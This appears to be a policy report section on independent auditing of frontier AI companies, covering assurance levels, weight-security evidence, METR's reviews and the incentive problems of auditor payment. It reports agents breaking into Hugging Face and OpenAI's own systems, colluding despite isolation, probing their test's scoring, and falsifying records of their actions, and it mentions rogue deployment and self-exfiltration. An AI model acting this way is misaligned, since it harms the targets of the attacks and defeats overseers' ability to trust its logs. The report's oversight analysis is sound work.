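Brundage and colleagues say an auditor should verify a company's claims about its safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They say the auditor must come from outside the company and have deep but secure access to non-public information. Both checks matter for voluntary codes because a company can truthfully claim to follow a framework that is far too weak.

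The plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time | Main access | Cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, written statements from the company | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
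| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Logs, computing records, records of decisions, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

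Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the few leading ones. They consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice, though some other professions would not call it an audit. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when they wrote, but they thought large investments might make AAL-3 ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by the end of that year. AAL-4 draws on arms control and could one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI.

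An auditor at the higher levels would see a developer's most valuable secrets, so developers have good reason to worry about leaks. Money is probably a smaller obstacle for those that spend billions of dollars a year on research. To reduce the risk of leaks, the plan has auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, under contracts that make them liable for breaches. The company should not be able to watch or influence the tests. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

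To keep auditors independent, the plan would ban lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and keep auditing separate from consulting. People who move between an audit firm and a developer would have to wait before working on that developer's audits. An audit firm should also avoid depending on one client for much of its income. Other professions often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI because there are few frontier developers. They also want an official body to inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

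### The evidence for one promise

Protecting model weights is a promise that suits an audit well, because a company can show an auditor details that would help a thief if it published them. Suppose a developer claims that only 40 employees can copy the weights of its best model. The four levels would call for roughly this evidence:

- **AAL-1:** the access policy, a list of the 40 people and a signed statement from the head of security. Testing the model reveals nothing about who can copy it, so the auditors would take the number largely on trust. They could catch a company that had no policy or whose documents disagreed.
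- **AAL-2:** permission records for a sample of the systems that store weights, reports on past security incidents and interviews with engineers. The auditors might discover that 300 accounts have access.
- **AAL-3:** permissions and access logs for every such system, which the auditors monitor for years. They would notice new accounts soon after the company created them.
- **AAL-4:** logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, checks on the hardware, unannounced visits to data centres and rewards for staff who report a theft. This could expose a company that keeps a secret copy.

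Checking every system instead of a sample makes a large difference. If a company stores weights on 50 systems and two are unprotected, auditors who inspect ten at random have a 64% chance of missing both, and those who inspect 25 still have a 24% chance. A list of employees would also omit AI agents, although a model that might copy its own weights counts as an insider threat under the EU code.

Many developers already hire conventional security auditors, whose methods are mature. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside checks on the protection of model weights are far less developed. A company can therefore hold a reputable security certificate even though no outsider has closely examined its promise to protect model weights.

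### What outside reviewers have seen

Some companies have shown METR material that they withhold from the public. For its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). A reviewer with this access can tell whether a redacted passage contains a trade secret or an embarrassing result, which neither the public version nor a scorecard can show.

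METR also assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, in what its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls a pilot exercise. It had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. METR published this in May, about two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The finding was too general to predict that attack, but it was a relevant warning from evaluators with inside access to the company.

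Companies do not have to act on what outside evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines 449 outside evaluations from March 2023 to August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider group of 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action. The 86% probably overstates how often companies did nothing, because a developer may fix a problem without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, but the public cannot tell those cases from neglect.

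### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let outsiders examine what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement in unusual detail. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models.

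The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored, whereas earlier accounts had suggested they were trying to steal its answers. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some records of their own actions. The cases METR found were small, but auditors usually treat a company's logs as evidence, so even an honest company may need tamper-evident logs.

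OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover and agreed with them on seven questions. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own computers, or the company's planned repairs. The investigators also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

METR had so much material and so little time that it relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model made errors, such as missing a large amount of data, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. METR could not rule out that the model had been deliberately misleading.

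OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could say whether anything important was missing, and it wrote that nothing was, apart from the cases it noted. It also admitted that a fear of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had influenced some of its editorial decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong praised the researchers but criticised these terms. One argued that no other industry would call the report independent, because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. That dependence is a serious weakness, but OpenAI did not simply control the result. It first offered two days, then invited the team back twice after METR raised questions about the data, and the extra transcripts made the findings more reliable.

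OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the 91-page outside report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's account before publication and did not check its claims. The outside investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, but little evidence of whether OpenAI's management had kept its safety promises.

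### Government testers

Governments can bring knowledge that private evaluators lack, such as classified information about cyberattacks. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that asks developers to submit their most powerful AI models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains that the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough.

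Developers can decline the tests, which are narrow. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than broader safety. The tests could expose a false claim that a model is useless to hackers, but they were not designed to check whether a company follows its own safety framework.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million. Brundage and colleagues single it out for publishing a relatively large amount about its methods and findings. They estimate that only a few hundred people in the world work full-time on evaluating frontier AI at specialist organisations. The same experts therefore often work with both companies and regulators. METR, for example, says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and computing credits,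 and it provides technical assistance to the EU's AI Office.

### The auditors that the accord promises

Under the 2026 accord, the next outside checks will come from auditors that the companies hire themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the six signatories are to hire them by 31 December 2026. Their deadline for minimum control standards and their target date for a board committee to review compliance both fall a month later.

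Because of this order, an auditor may start work with no standards to apply. The standards are internal, so each company appears free to write its own. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord does not require the company to show the findings to anyone else. Stan notes that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the task force that agreed the dates. Clayton used to run the US securities regulator, which requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, but his task force has announced no similar requirement for AI.

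In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The firm that helped design a company's controls could even audit them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gaps are real.

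It is unclear whom the companies will hire. Accounting and security firms know how to examine a company's procedures but may know little about dangerous behaviour in models. METR has the opposite strengths, and it took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation. The choice is also political. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research.

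*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a shared body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea and suggested copying the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. A shared body would make it harder for a company to seek out a lenient auditor. But the stockbrokers' body can fine its members or expel them from the business, and it answers to the securities regulator. An AI version would need similar backing to have the same effect.

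The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Brundage and colleagues mention that one benefit of audits for developers is evidence they can use in court. Even if an auditor examined only what the company wanted, a clean report might help the company argue that it had taken reasonable care.

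### When the audited company pays

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire an approved auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test another arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

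They took 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system changed four things:

- The regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

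Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors were inventing results that would pass.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the incentives seem to have mattered more than the auditors' characters. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the cut came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

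A conflict of interest can weaken a penalty by making detection less likely. A regulator that relied only on the old reports would have learned of at most 7 of the 59 plants over the limit, or about 12%. In the earlier example of two competing AI companies, a €600 million fine deterred cheating only if the chance of detection was above 37%.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much the payment method contributed on its own. AI audits are also harder to check, because two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether a company's managers take safety seriously. Tests of the model itself could be repeated by a second team on a stored copy, just as a technician can measure a chimney again the next day. Randomly assigning auditors would be difficult while so few people are qualified, and developers would worry about auditors who had just seen a rival's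 secrets.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy or large customers could pay instead. Insurers have a particular reason to want accurate findings, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The researchers do not recommend one method, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Under the accord's timetable, six of the largest AI companies should have hired their own auditors by then.

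Changing who pays the auditor would not be enough, since METR charged OpenAI nothing and still depended on the company for access. In Gujarat, the auditors had a legal role, and the regulator read their reports and could shut a plant down. An AI auditor paid independently would need a comparable right of access and an authority to which it could report problems.

### Evidence from staff

Employees can reveal information that a company would not show an auditor. People who knew OpenAI's Superalignment team told a journalist that the company had refused the team's requests for computing power, which is how the public found out. An auditor who saw only a summary of the safety budget might have missed the refusals.

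Staff have strong reasons to keep quiet. Many own shares that would lose value in a scandal, and the industry has few employers. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists exposed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken anyone's shares this way.

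California's SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, but its protection against retaliation is narrow. EU law probably offers American staff little more protection. An employee's account still needs checking, because one person may see only part of a decision or have a grudge against a manager.

Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers. The US securities regulator already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act offers similar rewards. At the same rates, the largest reward for a single violation of SB 53 would be $300,000, which might not be enough for a senior AI researcher to risk their career. The smallest reward from a €600 million fine under the AI Act would be €60 million.

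A tip can also make an audit much more effective. In the example of the 50 systems that store model weights, an engineer who named the two unprotected ones would eliminate the 64% chance that the auditors would miss both. But employees would need a way to reach the auditors without going through their managers, and the auditors would need the freedom to inspect systems outside their original plan, neither of which the accord's timetable provides for.
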